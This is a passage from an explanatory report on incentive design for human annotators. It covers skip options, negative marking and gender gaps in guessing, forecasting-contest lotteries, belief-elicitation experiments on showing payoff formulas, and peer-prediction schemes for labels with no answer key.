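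Li and Varshney simulated 50 workers, including seven spammers who answered everything at random and seven who skipped everything. The corrected weights gave the most accurate results, followed by the uncorrected weights and then a simple majority vote with no skip option. With more spammers, the uncorrected weights did worse than the simple vote. Geng and colleagues used the same correction and found a similar pattern. In their simulation, discarding everyone who answered everything worked about as well as making no correction.

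The simulated honest workers skip questions more or less at random, which makes the method look better than it is. A real crowd may include a pharmacist who knows all six answers, and the method would treat the pharmacist as a likely spammer. Gold questions can distinguish the pharmacist from a spammer, but a spammer who guesses at random still gets three two-option gold questions right one time in eight, so the requester would need more than three.

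### Bonuses for top scorers

A requester might try to save money by evaluating every rater with a proper scoring rule and paying a bonus only to the best. Forecasting competitions commonly work this way. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that paying only the winner removes the incentive for honesty, because contestants care about finishing first instead of their average score.

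In their example, two people compete for a prize by forecasting the same event. The first believes it has an 80 percent chance, and the second says 90 percent. If the first forecaster honestly says 80, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20 percent chance. If they say 95 instead, they win if it does happen, which they think has an 80 percent chance. Exaggerating lowers their expected quadratic score but makes them four times as likely to win the prize.

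Real competitors do this kind of thing. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict US college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Adding more items doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by understating their confidence, however many events there are. Suppose a rater is correctly 70 percent sure about each of 32 items, and the rivals know nothing and always say 50 percent. If the rater honestly says 70, they lose when 13 or more of their answers are wrong, and win 87 percent of the time. If they say 60, they lose only when 15 or more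 are wrong, and win 97 percent of the time. Weak forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate their confidence and hope for luck, so a requester would receive understated confidence from the best raters and overstated confidence from the worst.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will stay roughly truthful if both think they can win and neither can predict the other's reports or the outcomes well. But even when reports are honest, the prize may not go to the best forecaster. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) used simulations to show that the winner of a large tournament is less likely to be one of the best forecasters than most people would expect.

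Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best, so they propose a lottery. Each of the n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organiser then subtracts the average score of the others from the contestant's own score, divides the result by n and adds it to that chance. Contestants can't change their rivals' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score. In the two-person example, the forecaster who believes 80 percent now has a 50.5 percent chance of winning by saying 80 and a 49.4 percent chance by saying 95.

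Skill makes little difference in this lottery because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 raters would win at most 2 percent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a version that holds a separate lottery for each item and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. It can also rank contestants for a requester who wants to reward several people. If the items are independent, the most accurate contestant's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of items grows. But honesty remains optimal only if contestants also believe that one item carries no information about the others. This condition fails when one unclear guideline determines the answers to many items.

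The lotteries also need many items. According to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, the number needed to find the best of n contestants grows as n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. For 100 raters, that means roughly a hundred times as many items. They add that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has ever used such a lottery, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. Their alternative, WOMAC, scores each contestant against the combination of other contestants' predictions that best fits the outcomes. On real forecasting data, it predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scoring did, but they don't prove that honesty is the best strategy under it.

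Witkowski and colleagues say a single prize attracts more publicity and saves the organiser from making many small payments. Neither advantage matters much on an annotation platform that already pays every rater for every batch. The platform can avoid a contest by paying raters according to their own scores, or by giving each a separate chance at a fixed prize, as Hossain and Okui do.

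## Do penalties for wrong answers make people abstain too much?

Loss-aversion models predict that people will skip questions they would do better to answer. Many exams deduct marks for wrong answers, which is called negative marking, so they can be used to test this prediction.

If a question has k options, the usual penalty is 1/(k − 1) of a mark. A blind guess is right once in k attempts, so on average it earns

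1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2012) describes the scoring rule then used by the SAT, a US college entrance test. Each question had five options. Students earned one mark for a right answer, lost a quarter of a mark for a wrong one, and earned zero for a skip. A blind guess also earned zero on average, so students gained nothing by making one. But a student who could rule out even one option would be right a quarter of the time when guessing among the rest, and would gain a sixteenth of a mark on average.

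Under negative marking, the confidence threshold for answering is 1/k, where k is the number of options. With five options that is 20 percent, compared with 60 percent in the earlier scheme that paid 6 cents for "unsure". Negative marking therefore gives people much less reason to abstain, and a student who wants the highest average score should hardly ever skip a question.

### Skipping questions that were worth answering

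Baldiga ran an experiment at Harvard Business School to find out who skips questions even when guessing would raise their expected score. The 406 participants, 215 of them women, were given 20 history questions from SAT practice tests and could earn 50 cents per mark. For 102 of them, wrong answers carried no penalty. The other 304 lost a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. Baldiga had cut each question to four options, so a blind guess had a 25 percent chance of being right, above the 20 percent needed to break even under the penalty. Anyone trying to earn the most on average should have answered every question, with or without the penalty.

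Without the penalty, all but one person did. With it, people skipped the following number of questions on average:

| How Baldiga introduced the test | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| As history questions | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| As questions from the SAT | 1.1 | 2.0 |

People skipped over 40 percent fewer questions when the introduction mentioned the SAT, although the payments were the same. Baldiga suggests that the mention may have reminded them of the common advice to guess after ruling out one option. Each session used only one introduction, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a requester who gets too many "unsure" labels could try adding a sentence of advice about guessing before changing the pay.

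Later in the session, everyone had to answer the same 20 questions again and state how likely each answer was to be right. To encourage honesty, Baldiga offered to let a robot with randomly chosen accuracy answer instead. People named the lowest accuracy at which they would let the robot answer, and they did best by naming their true confidence, however much they disliked risk.

People were fairly sure of the answers they had skipped. Men's average confidence in those answers was about 55 percent and women's about 61 percent, roughly three times the threshold for answering. Loss aversion of the usual strength would raise that threshold only to 36 percent. When they had to answer the skipped questions, they got 39 percent right. So they were overconfident, but they still skipped too often. Better calibration alone wouldn't have fixed the excess skipping, and might have made it worse.

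Women skipped more questions than men who knew the same amount, and Baldiga found no significant gender difference in confidence after controlling for knowledge. Baldiga also offered people gambles with the same payoffs as the questions but with known odds, and women turned down more of them. Risk preferences explain part of the gap in skipping, but less than half of it, according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*.

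Each skipped question lowered people's scores by about a quarter of a mark. Women scored 0.47 marks lower than men with the same number of right answers in the second round, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap shrank to 0.17 marks and was no longer statistically significant once Baldiga accounted for the number of skipped questions.

A similar difference between raters could matter more under double-or-nothing pay. At a threshold of 50 percent, a cautious rater who skips a gold question at 75 percent confidence gives up a third of the expected bonus, so two raters with the same knowledge could earn quite different amounts.

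Experience might reduce excessive skipping, since raters label hundreds of items, while Baldiga's subjects took one short test without feedback. But the students from top universities, who had presumably done well on such tests before, showed no sign of having learned to skip less. Among the 54 of these students who got the plain introduction and the penalty, women skipped 3.9 questions on average and men skipped 1.9.

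Baldiga also gave 52 people a penalty of a full mark, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. They skipped about 2.2 questions on average, compared with 2.9 under the quarter-mark penalty. Women skipped fewer questions than under the smaller penalty and men skipped more, though the men's change was not statistically significant. The group was small, and two men who skipped 14 and 17 questions raised the average considerably. But the result fits Shah and Zhou's suspicion that moderate changes in the amounts make little difference to workers. If they are right, setting a threshold of exactly 67 or 80 percent will achieve less than the formulas suggest.

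### What happened in real exams

Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied what happened when Chile removed the penalty from its national university entrance exam. Women had skipped considerably more questions than men, and this gap shrank after the change. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

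The smaller gap in skipping is unsurprising, because without a penalty nobody has a reason to leave a question blank. The change in scores is more informative, since it suggests that some able women had been skipping questions they would have gained marks by answering, even in an exam where they had good reason to think carefully about strategy.

A mistake made while the penalty was in force provides a smaller piece of evidence. According to *Liceo de San Bernardo*, a notice from Chile's council of university rectors (CRUCH), 439 students received instructions saying they would not lose marks for wrong answers on the language test. They left significantly fewer questions blank than usual, and the council decided to mark their papers without the penalty. These students were not a random sample, but they sat the same test as everyone else, so the instructions probably caused the difference.

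Penalties for wrong answers don't hurt women on every exam. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports an experiment that randomised which questions carried penalties in a microeconomics final taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women did better than men on both parts of the exam, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

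These results can be compatible because students lose more by skipping questions they know more about. Under the old SAT rule, skipping a question gives up an average of a sixteenth of a mark at 25 percent confidence and half a mark at 60 percent. The Spanish students may have skipped mostly questions they knew little about. A requester could check whether raters do the same by asking them to answer a sample of the items they skipped.

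The gender gap in skipping questions also varies by subject. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, a study of Turkish university admissions, found that women skipped more than men only on the quantitative track. Within that track, the gap was wider in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. Students' views of their own ability explained part of the difference. A requester should therefore not assume that raters will be as cautious on one kind of item as they are on another.

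WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024) describes an exam that reduced the number of options per question. Test-takers answered nine more questions on average in 2015 than in 2014. Women skipped more questions than men in the top half of scorers, but men skipped more in the bottom fifth. Fewer options make a guess more likely to succeed, which may explain the increase in answers, though other things may also have changed between the two years.

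Since requesters can't fine crowdworkers, exams that reward skipping are the most relevant. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel analysed about 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics tests. Wrong answers always scored zero. Skipping also scored zero on half of the questions, but earned one point on the other half. Women skipped significantly more than men when skipping earned a point, particularly among older and more able participants, and this lowered their final scores. A bonus for abstaining can therefore make people abstain too much, just as a penalty for mistakes can.

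Exam boards can solve the problem by dropping the penalty, which Baldiga suggests as one option. This is reasonable for an exam, which only has to compare students. If everyone answers every question, differences in willingness to guess stop affecting the scores. But if a requester dropped the penalty, annotators would go back to guessing, and each wrong guess would enter the dataset as a label.

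### "Don't know" answers in surveys

People also differ in how readily they admit ignorance when a wrong answer has no penalty. The Argument's *What women "don't know"* covers 98 poll questions that offered "I don't know" as a response. Women chose it more often than men, by an average of less than 5 percentage points. Baldiga cites a 1991 study of high school students in Jerusalem, in which girls skipped more questions than boys even when there was no penalty and the instructions told everyone to guess. Removing the penalty may therefore not remove the difference, although it did in Baldiga's own experiment.

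Survey researchers face the same choice as requesters. A "don't know" option can keep uninformed answers out of the data, but it can also hide partial knowledge. Baldiga cites Mondak and Anderson (2004), who attributed 20 to 40 percent of the gender gap in political knowledge to men's greater tendency to give an uninformed answer instead of "I don't know". Some of those answers are right by luck, so counting right answers overstates how much guessers know.

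In Baldiga's second round, people had to answer questions they had earlier skipped. They got 39 percent right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. That result would be expected if they knew the answers to about 19 of every 100 skipped questions and guessed blindly at the other 81. So people had some knowledge of the questions they skipped, but they still got most of them wrong.

Whether these people abstained too much depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under the exam's rule they did, because an answer was worth giving at 20 percent confidence. But a requester who uses each label on its own, and thinks a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, would want answers only above 50 percent confidence. That requester would be better off without the answers these people skipped. If several raters vote on each item, those answers could still be useful, as long as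 the raters' mistakes are spread over different options.

In a pilot study, Baldiga tried a button that avoids this choice, labelled "I don't know, but my guess is" and followed by a space for one of the four answers. The 66 people in this part of the pilot received $20 regardless of how they answered the 25 questions. Women used the button 6.4 times on average and men 3.4 times. Women's guesses were right 38 percent of the time and men's 34 percent. Women had about two fewer right answers than men when these guesses were left out. Counting them reduced the difference to 0.8, which was not statistically significant.

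This looks like a better design for annotation than a plain skip, because the requester gets both the answer and the warning. People used the button for about a fifth of the questions without being paid to, which is close to the skipping rate in Shah and Zhou's bridge task. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the similarity adds to the suspicion that the skip button itself caused much of the skipping in Shah and Zhou's experiment.

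The pilot paid a fixed amount, so participants lost no pay by admitting they were unsure. Honesty can count against raters whose clients reject "unsure" labels, and a guess button would help them only if the client stopped treating its use as a failure.

### Giving credit for partial knowledge

Exams can also reduce skipping by giving credit for incomplete knowledge. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared this with negative marking and found that the share of students who left at least one question blank was on average 28 percent lower with elimination testing. Average grades did not rise. Elimination testing collects much the same information as Shah and colleagues' scheme for selecting several answers, and these results suggest that people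 who would otherwise abstain will provide it.

Under certainty-based marking, students choose an answer and say how sure they are of it. For example, a "fairly sure" answer might earn 1 mark if right and nothing if wrong, while a "certain" answer earns 2 marks if right and loses 3 if wrong. A student with confidence p expects p marks from "fairly sure" and 2p − 3(1 − p) from "certain", so "certain" has the higher expected mark only when p is above 75 percent. Skipping earns nothing, so a student with any chance of being right can expect to gain by answering "fairly sure".

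*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* cites a study in which first-year university students answered SAT questions. Men did significantly better when wrong answers carried no penalty. When students also scored their confidence in each answer, the gender difference was not significant. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the students were well calibrated or that practice improved their calibration.

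A finer method lets people spread tokens over the possible answers in proportion to how likely they think each one is. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy* (2021) used this method to study financial literacy, where women choose "do not know" much more often than men in standard surveys. It concluded that these responses don't show that women are afraid to answer. According to PsyPost's *Updating the multiple choice test reveals a hidden cognitive advantage in women*, many women spread their tokens widely on a question about interest and inflation, and the gender difference in actual knowledge was tiny and not statistically significant. Placing tokens takes longer than clicking "unsure", so a requester might save them for items on which raters often abstain.

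## Does knowing the incentives make stated confidence more honest?

Showing raters the full formula that sets their pay for stated confidence may make them less honest. In the best-known test, people who saw the payoffs misreported almost twice as often as people who didn't. Requesters have to weigh this when deciding how much of the formula to show, because showing all of it also seems fair and lets raters check for themselves that honesty pays best.

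### The urn experiment

Danz and colleagues asked undergraduates in Pittsburgh to report how likely a computer was to pick a red urn rather than a blue one. In each of ten rounds, the screen showed the chance of red, for example 8 in 10, so an honest student only had to enter that number with a slider. The binarized rule turned each report into a chance of winning $8.

The researchers told everyone that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 people each, differed in what else they learned about the payoffs. In the table, a false report is any report that differed from the number on the screen.

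| What participants knew about the payoffs | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

When participants had full information about the payoffs, their false reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points, so most weren't accidental slider errors. When the true chance wasn't 50 percent, more than half of the false reports fell between it and 50, and about a third erred towards the nearer extreme. Danz and colleagues found no tendency to shift reports towards 50 when participants weren't given payoff details.

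The payoffs show why 50 percent is tempting. If the chance of red is 80 percent, the overall chance of winning is 0.8 times the chance of winning when the urn is red plus 0.2 times the chance when it is blue:

| Report | Wins if red | Wins if blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70 percent instead of 80 lowers the expected prize by only 8 cents. One student stayed at 50 because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". The temptation to understate confidence can be even greater for people who are nearly certain. If someone with a 99 percent chance of red reports 89, their chance of winning the prize rises from 2 to 21 percent if the outcome is blue and falls by only about one percentage point if it is red.

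The calculator, which worked out the overall chance for any report, removed the pull towards 50 but left many false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate from the differences between the groups that 38 percent of the false reports on uneven chances came from the task itself, for instance from confusion. They attribute about 25 percent to difficulty in combining the two chances and 37 percent to something else about the incentives, perhaps a wish to have a decent chance whichever urn came up. These rough figures suggest that better arithmetic wouldn't solve the whole problem. Students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

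Danz and colleagues also tested the payoffs without asking people to state a probability. They offered 162 people a choice between 11 pairs of winning chances, the same pairs that the binarized rule produces, and told them how likely each half of the pair was to count. Most people did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the red half had a 20 percent chance of counting, 51 percent picked a more even pair than the best one and 20 percent picked a more lopsided one. These people weren't told which choice was best, so they had less help than the students in the urn task. Still, it is hard to argue that a payment formula encourages honesty if most people wouldn't choose the honest option on its payoffs alone.

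Another group started without payoff details, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. In those last two rounds, when the chance wasn't 50 percent, about 9 percent of reports moved towards 50 and 27.5 percent moved towards the nearer extreme. This breakdown doesn't fit well with Danz and colleagues' description of the rise as growing centre bias. Reports may have moved towards the extremes because the feedback covered only the urn that had come up. When the chance of red is 80 percent, the urn is usually red, so a student who had reported 80 would usually see a winning chance of 96 percent and might notice that a higher report would have earned more.

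### Beliefs that people have to work out

Annotators don't have a number on the screen to copy, so the urn result might not apply to them. Another part of the same experiment is closer to their situation. After the first report, the students saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and revised their estimates. Full payoff information still did harm here, though less than in the copying task. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50 percent, 41 percent of the estimates from students with full information were more than 15 points off, compared with 32 percent from students without it. Students with full information also answered exactly 50 percent about four times as often.

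Another experiment asked people about their own performance, which is closer still to asking raters how sure they are. Students added two-digit numbers, competed in groups of four, and then stated how likely they were to have come first. Without payoff details, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, mainly because the men's reports moved towards the centre. Showing raters the payoffs could therefore hide real differences in how confident they are.

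This distortion would be hard to correct afterwards. Under a simple model that Danz and colleagues fitted to their urn data, people with an 80 percent chance of red report about 71 on average, and people with a 70 percent chance report about 67. But those averages mix people who report honestly with people who move their reports to 50. If a requester stretched every report away from the centre, the honest ones would become too extreme. Danz and colleagues tried to recover the missing gender gap from the distorted reports but couldn't.

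The quadratic rule has the same problem as the binarized rule. In an online version of the urn task, showing the payoffs raised false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 percent. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review two ways to test whether a scheme encourages honesty in practice. An indirect test looks at how people behave within the scheme, for instance with and without payoff details. A direct test offers people the bare payoffs and checks whether they pick the option theory predicts. They conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs fail.

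*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the centre bias. This makes a mistake in the original analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

### Paying for confidence or simply asking

All the groups in the urn task could win money, including those who weren't shown the payoffs. The experiment therefore supports hiding the details of a reward, but not removing the reward itself.

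In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) tested payment itself on 470 US Mechanical Turk workers, who resemble annotators much more than Pittsburgh undergraduates do. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three payment methods. One group received a flat 20 cents for each stated belief, and another was paid under the binarized rule.

The third group faced a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism (BDM), which works like the robot in Baldiga's experiment, except that a lottery with a random chance of winning replaces the robot. Someone who states too low a probability may get a lottery that is worse than a bet on the statement itself, while stating too high a probability may mean missing a better lottery.

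On events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, the three groups were about equally accurate on average. Workers paid a flat fee took the least time, and workers found BDM the hardest to understand. So for questions like these, the requester would have paid for extra instructions without getting more accurate answers.

Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking people for their belief. BDM also reduced accuracy, though by less. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort. People who were good at reasoning about probability made smaller errors under BDM, but not under the binarized rule. This fits the results of Danz and colleagues, because the trade-off between the two winning chances can tempt even people who understand percentages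 to misreport their beliefs.

### Where incentives have helped

Danz and colleagues themselves cite six studies in which incentives improved reports. In three of them, a payment rule that rewards honesty did better than one that doesn't. This is a fairly weak test, because a rule such as linear pay gives people a reason to exaggerate. The comparisons by Hossain and Okui and by Erkal and colleagues are limited in a similar way, because the binarized rule could do better than the quadratic rule and still do worse than an unpaid question.

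The other three studies compared paid beliefs with unpaid ones, and their results depend on how success is measured. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's *Belief Elicitation* compared unpaid answers with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. It checked whether each person's probabilities added up, how well they predicted that person's own behaviour, and how they compared with outside facts. According to Burdea and Woon, laboratory studies of this kind suggest that paid beliefs predict people's own choices better but are no closer to the truth.

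Stated confidence that matches raters' actions may be enough for a requester who wants to know what raters believe. But identifying which labels are likely to be wrong requires stated confidence that matches the facts, and the evidence that payment achieves this is much weaker.

The amount of thought a question needs also matters. Burdea and Woon asked workers how likely it was that statements such as "West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy" were true. Workers paid the flat fee answered exactly 50 percent most often, and workers paid under the binarized rule did so least often. When the binarized group gave other answers, those answers were also more likely to be on the correct side of 50.

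This looks like the opposite of the urn result, but both can be true because people say 50 percent for different reasons. In the urn task, students already had the right number and moved towards 50 to even out their chances. A worker who half remembers a fact about West Virginia may say 50 to avoid thinking about it, and a bonus gives that worker a reason to think. Annotation involves a lot of half-remembered facts, so payment might help raters more than the urn task suggests. But the benefit would have to come from extra effort, which a rater can make without seeing a table of winning chances.

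Less-educated workers were also more accurate on the known probabilities under one of the paid methods. Burdea and Woon had quizzed all their workers on the probability scale and the payment method and corrected wrong answers, which may have helped the less-educated workers in particular. Danz and colleagues kept their instructions short and acknowledge that more training might have improved understanding. Ten minutes of training is little time for a rater who will label thousands of items, but in the urn task even participants with the calculator were less honest than the group that saw no payoffs.

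Results from memory research are similarly modest. *Reducing cheap talk?* reports two experiments on whether money makes people better at predicting what they will remember. It separates calibration from resolution, which is how well people's predictions distinguish items they later remember from items they forget. The effect of money on resolution was inconsistent and small at best.

### Possible gains and possible losses

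Even a well-explained bonus can change how sure people feel. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018) showed people two striped patterns and asked which had the stronger contrast. After choosing, people saw whether they could win a euro in that round, lose one, or neither. They then stated their confidence, from 50 to 100 percent, under a payment method much like BDM. Because they learned the stake only after choosing, it couldn't affect how often they were right.

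The money's one good effect was to make people's confidence better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The first experiment found this improvement when a euro was at stake, whether people stood to win it or lose it. The second found it again when the payment depended on honest confidence, but not when it depended only on the choice being right. This is some evidence that paying for confidence, and not just for answers, makes people weigh what they saw more carefully. Two further experiments found no additional benefit from larger stakes, so the presence of a reward may matter more than its size.

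In the first experiment, the chance of winning a euro also raised stated confidence by about 2 percentage points, and the risk of losing one lowered it by about the same amount. People were already about 11 points overconfident with nothing at stake, so possible gains made their calibration worse and possible losses improved it. The shift also appeared when pay depended only on making the right choice, so people were probably not trying to game the confidence payment.

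Incentives could shift stated confidence even in a task that pays cents per item, where an effect of two percentage points per euro sounds negligible. In the third experiment, which included stakes of 10 cents, switching from a possible loss to a possible gain raised confidence by about 4 points by itself, and each extra euro added about 1 more point. If raters react the same way, whether the requester describes the payment as a bonus or a deduction could matter more than the amount.

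Most people are overconfident, and a requester who wants to correct this would do better to adjust raters' reports using their results on gold questions than to describe the payment as something they can lose. Lebreton and colleagues point out that their data can't show whether possible losses make people judge their confidence better or merely lower every report. If losses merely lower every report, an underconfident rater would become even less well calibrated. Where raters can skip items, loss aversion may also make them withhold useful answers.

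Raters are unlikely to correct this bias by themselves. It lowered a well-calibrated person's chance of winning by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone already overconfident by 11 points, the overconfidence and the bias together lowered the chance of winning by about 2 points, which nobody would notice over a few dozen items.

Later work supports the basic finding. In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, people learned by trial and error either to win money or to avoid losing it. They learned equally well in both cases but were less confident when avoiding losses, even when the researchers paid them for honest confidence. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and colleagues (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, found a weaker bias when people hadn't made a choice themselves. This suggests an easy change to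 try in annotation: a requester could ask raters how likely the chatbot's answer is to be wrong, instead of asking for a verdict and then how sure they are of it. Both versions give the same information on a yes/no question.

### What to tell raters

On this evidence, the best choice is to tell raters that honesty pays best and describe the rule briefly in words, without the payoff table. In the urn task, students who got such a description misreported about as often as students who got none.

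Their description was short enough for an annotation guideline. The computer draws two random numbers. If the urn is red, the student wins if their report is higher than the smaller number. If the urn is blue, the student wins if their report is lower than the larger number. The chances of winning are exactly the same as under the binarized rule. For example, a report of 80 loses on red only if both numbers are above 80, which happens 4 percent of the time.

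Danz and colleagues are uneasy about withholding payoff details from the people the payoffs are supposed to motivate. The objection is stronger for workers who depend on the money. A reasonable compromise is to give the full formula to anyone who asks. Danz and colleagues offered this at the end of the session to the 60 students who had seen no payoff details, and only one asked.

The requester must also be sure that the statement is true. It is true for the binarized rule under the assumptions described earlier, and for the quadratic rule if raters don't mind risk. In both cases, someone must eventually establish the right answer to at least the gold questions. The statement is false for linear pay, flat pay and bonuses for top scorers. It is also false for the quadratic rule used by itself when raters choose among three or more answers and state their confidence in their choice. Payments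 based on other raters' answers need further assumptions.

A requester who makes this promise also has to stop rejecting batches for having too many low-confidence answers, because a rejection can cost an honest rater more than the bonus is worth.

Hiding the payoffs may not work for long. Students who saw their winning chances after each round were misreporting as often as the fully informed group within four rounds, and annotators work for weeks. A requester could slow this learning by paying one total per batch instead of showing the payment for each item. Telling raters how often they were right would probably be more useful, for instance that 65 percent of the answers they had marked as 80 percent certain were correct. That gives them something to learn from besides the payment rule.

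Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precise answers to allow stronger incentives. For example, a requester could ask only whether a rater is more than 60 percent sure. Under the earlier scheme that pays 10 cents for a right answer and 6 for "unsure", a rater who is 80 percent sure loses an average of 2 cents by pressing "unsure", or a fifth of the maximum payment. Under the binarized rule, stating 60 instead of 80 would lower the same rater's chance of winning by only 4 percentage points. The simpler question gives the requester less detail, but raters have a much clearer reason to answer it honestly unless they are close to the threshold.

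## Can honest uncertainty be bought when nobody knows the right answer?

Scoring rules, skip payments and double-or-nothing bonuses all require someone to know the right answer for at least some of the items. A requester with thousands of unchecked medical answers, or with preference labels that have no answer key, can only compare raters' reports with each other. Peer prediction pays raters based on the statistical relation between their reports and those of others. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for paying raters without an answer key.

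### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two raters whenever their labels match. Von Ahn and Dabbish turned it into a computer game in 2004, in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored if they described it with the same word. Lehmann illustrates the scheme's weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species but doubts that their partner will does better to type "lynx" than the more precise "Iberian lynx".

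The same thing happens to a rater who has looked up the warfarin question and knows that the chatbot's answer is wrong. If they expect 70 percent of other raters to miss the error, and a match pays 10 cents, then "incorrect" earns 3 cents on average and "correct" earns 7. The fewer raters who know about the error, the less an honest answer earns. An honest "unsure" earns only a cent on average if one rater in ten says "unsure" about this item.

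Output agreement gives raters a reason to be honest only if each rater's own answer is also the one they most expect from the other rater. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) calls such answers self-dominating. This condition can easily fail when most of the chatbot answers being rated are sound, because a rater who spots an error may still expect the other rater to see nothing wrong.

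### Scoring a label as a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed the original peer-prediction method for product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The requester treats each label as a forecast of what another rater will say, and uses a proper scoring rule to decide how much to pay for it.

Their numerical example also works for chatbot answers. Half of the answers are sound and half are faulty. Raters report "no error" for 85 percent of the sound answers and 45 percent of the faulty ones, and everybody knows these rates. When a rater finds an error, the chance that the answer is faulty is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.15), or 79 percent. Therefore, the chance that a second rater also reports an error is 0.79 × 0.55 + 0.21 × 0.15, or 46 percent. For a rater who finds no error, the same calculation gives 29 percent.

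Under output agreement, the rater who found an error would hide it, because "no error" has a 54 percent chance of matching. Under peer prediction, the requester converts "error" into a forecast of 46 percent and "no error" into a forecast of 29 percent. With 20 cents at stake, the quadratic rule pays:

| First rater's label | Second rater says "error" | Second rater says "no error" |
|---|---|---|
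| "Error" | 14.3¢ | 15.7¢ |
| "No error" | 9.9¢ | 18.3¢ |

A rater who found an error expects 15.0 cents for reporting it and 14.4 for hiding it. (Miller and colleagues use the logarithmic rule, which gives scores of about −0.69 and −0.75.) The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, because the requester makes the forecast. Honesty pays best for each rater as long as the others are honest, which makes it a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models, scoring each model's answer by how well it helps another model predict a third model's answer.

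The method can also accommodate "unsure". A rater who learned nothing from reading the answer expects the second rater to report an error 35 percent of the time, so the requester can treat "unsure" as a forecast of 35 percent. If the second rater gives a verdict, an uninformed rater then earns 15.45 cents for "unsure", 15.38 for guessing "no error" and 15.19 for guessing "error". The honest answer earns the most, but less than a tenth of a cent more than guessing "no error".

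Annotators can also give coarser reports. Miller and colleagues prove that if items come in only two types, and stronger impressions are stronger evidence, the requester can divide the range of beliefs into any number of equal bands and still pay annotators so that they do best by choosing the band their belief falls in. Three bands might be "probably faulty", "unsure" and "probably sound". They leave open whether this works with more than two types.

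The warfarin rater still has a reason to lie. If the rater reports "error", the requester forecasts that 46 percent of other raters would agree, but this rater knows that the interaction is obscure and expects only 10 percent to notice it. The 29 percent forecast that goes with "no error" is closer to that belief, so the rater earns 17.5 cents on average by giving the false label and only 15.5 by giving the true one. Miller and colleagues recognise that private knowledge can cause such distortions. They propose letting raters also report what they know about how other people will see the item, so that the requester can correct the forecast.

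Raters can also earn more by not reading the items. If they all always say "no error", each earns 18.3 cents per item, compared with an average of 15.6 cents if they are all honest. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a modification that makes honesty pay more than any other equilibrium, but the requester still has to know everything about raters' initial beliefs.

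### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

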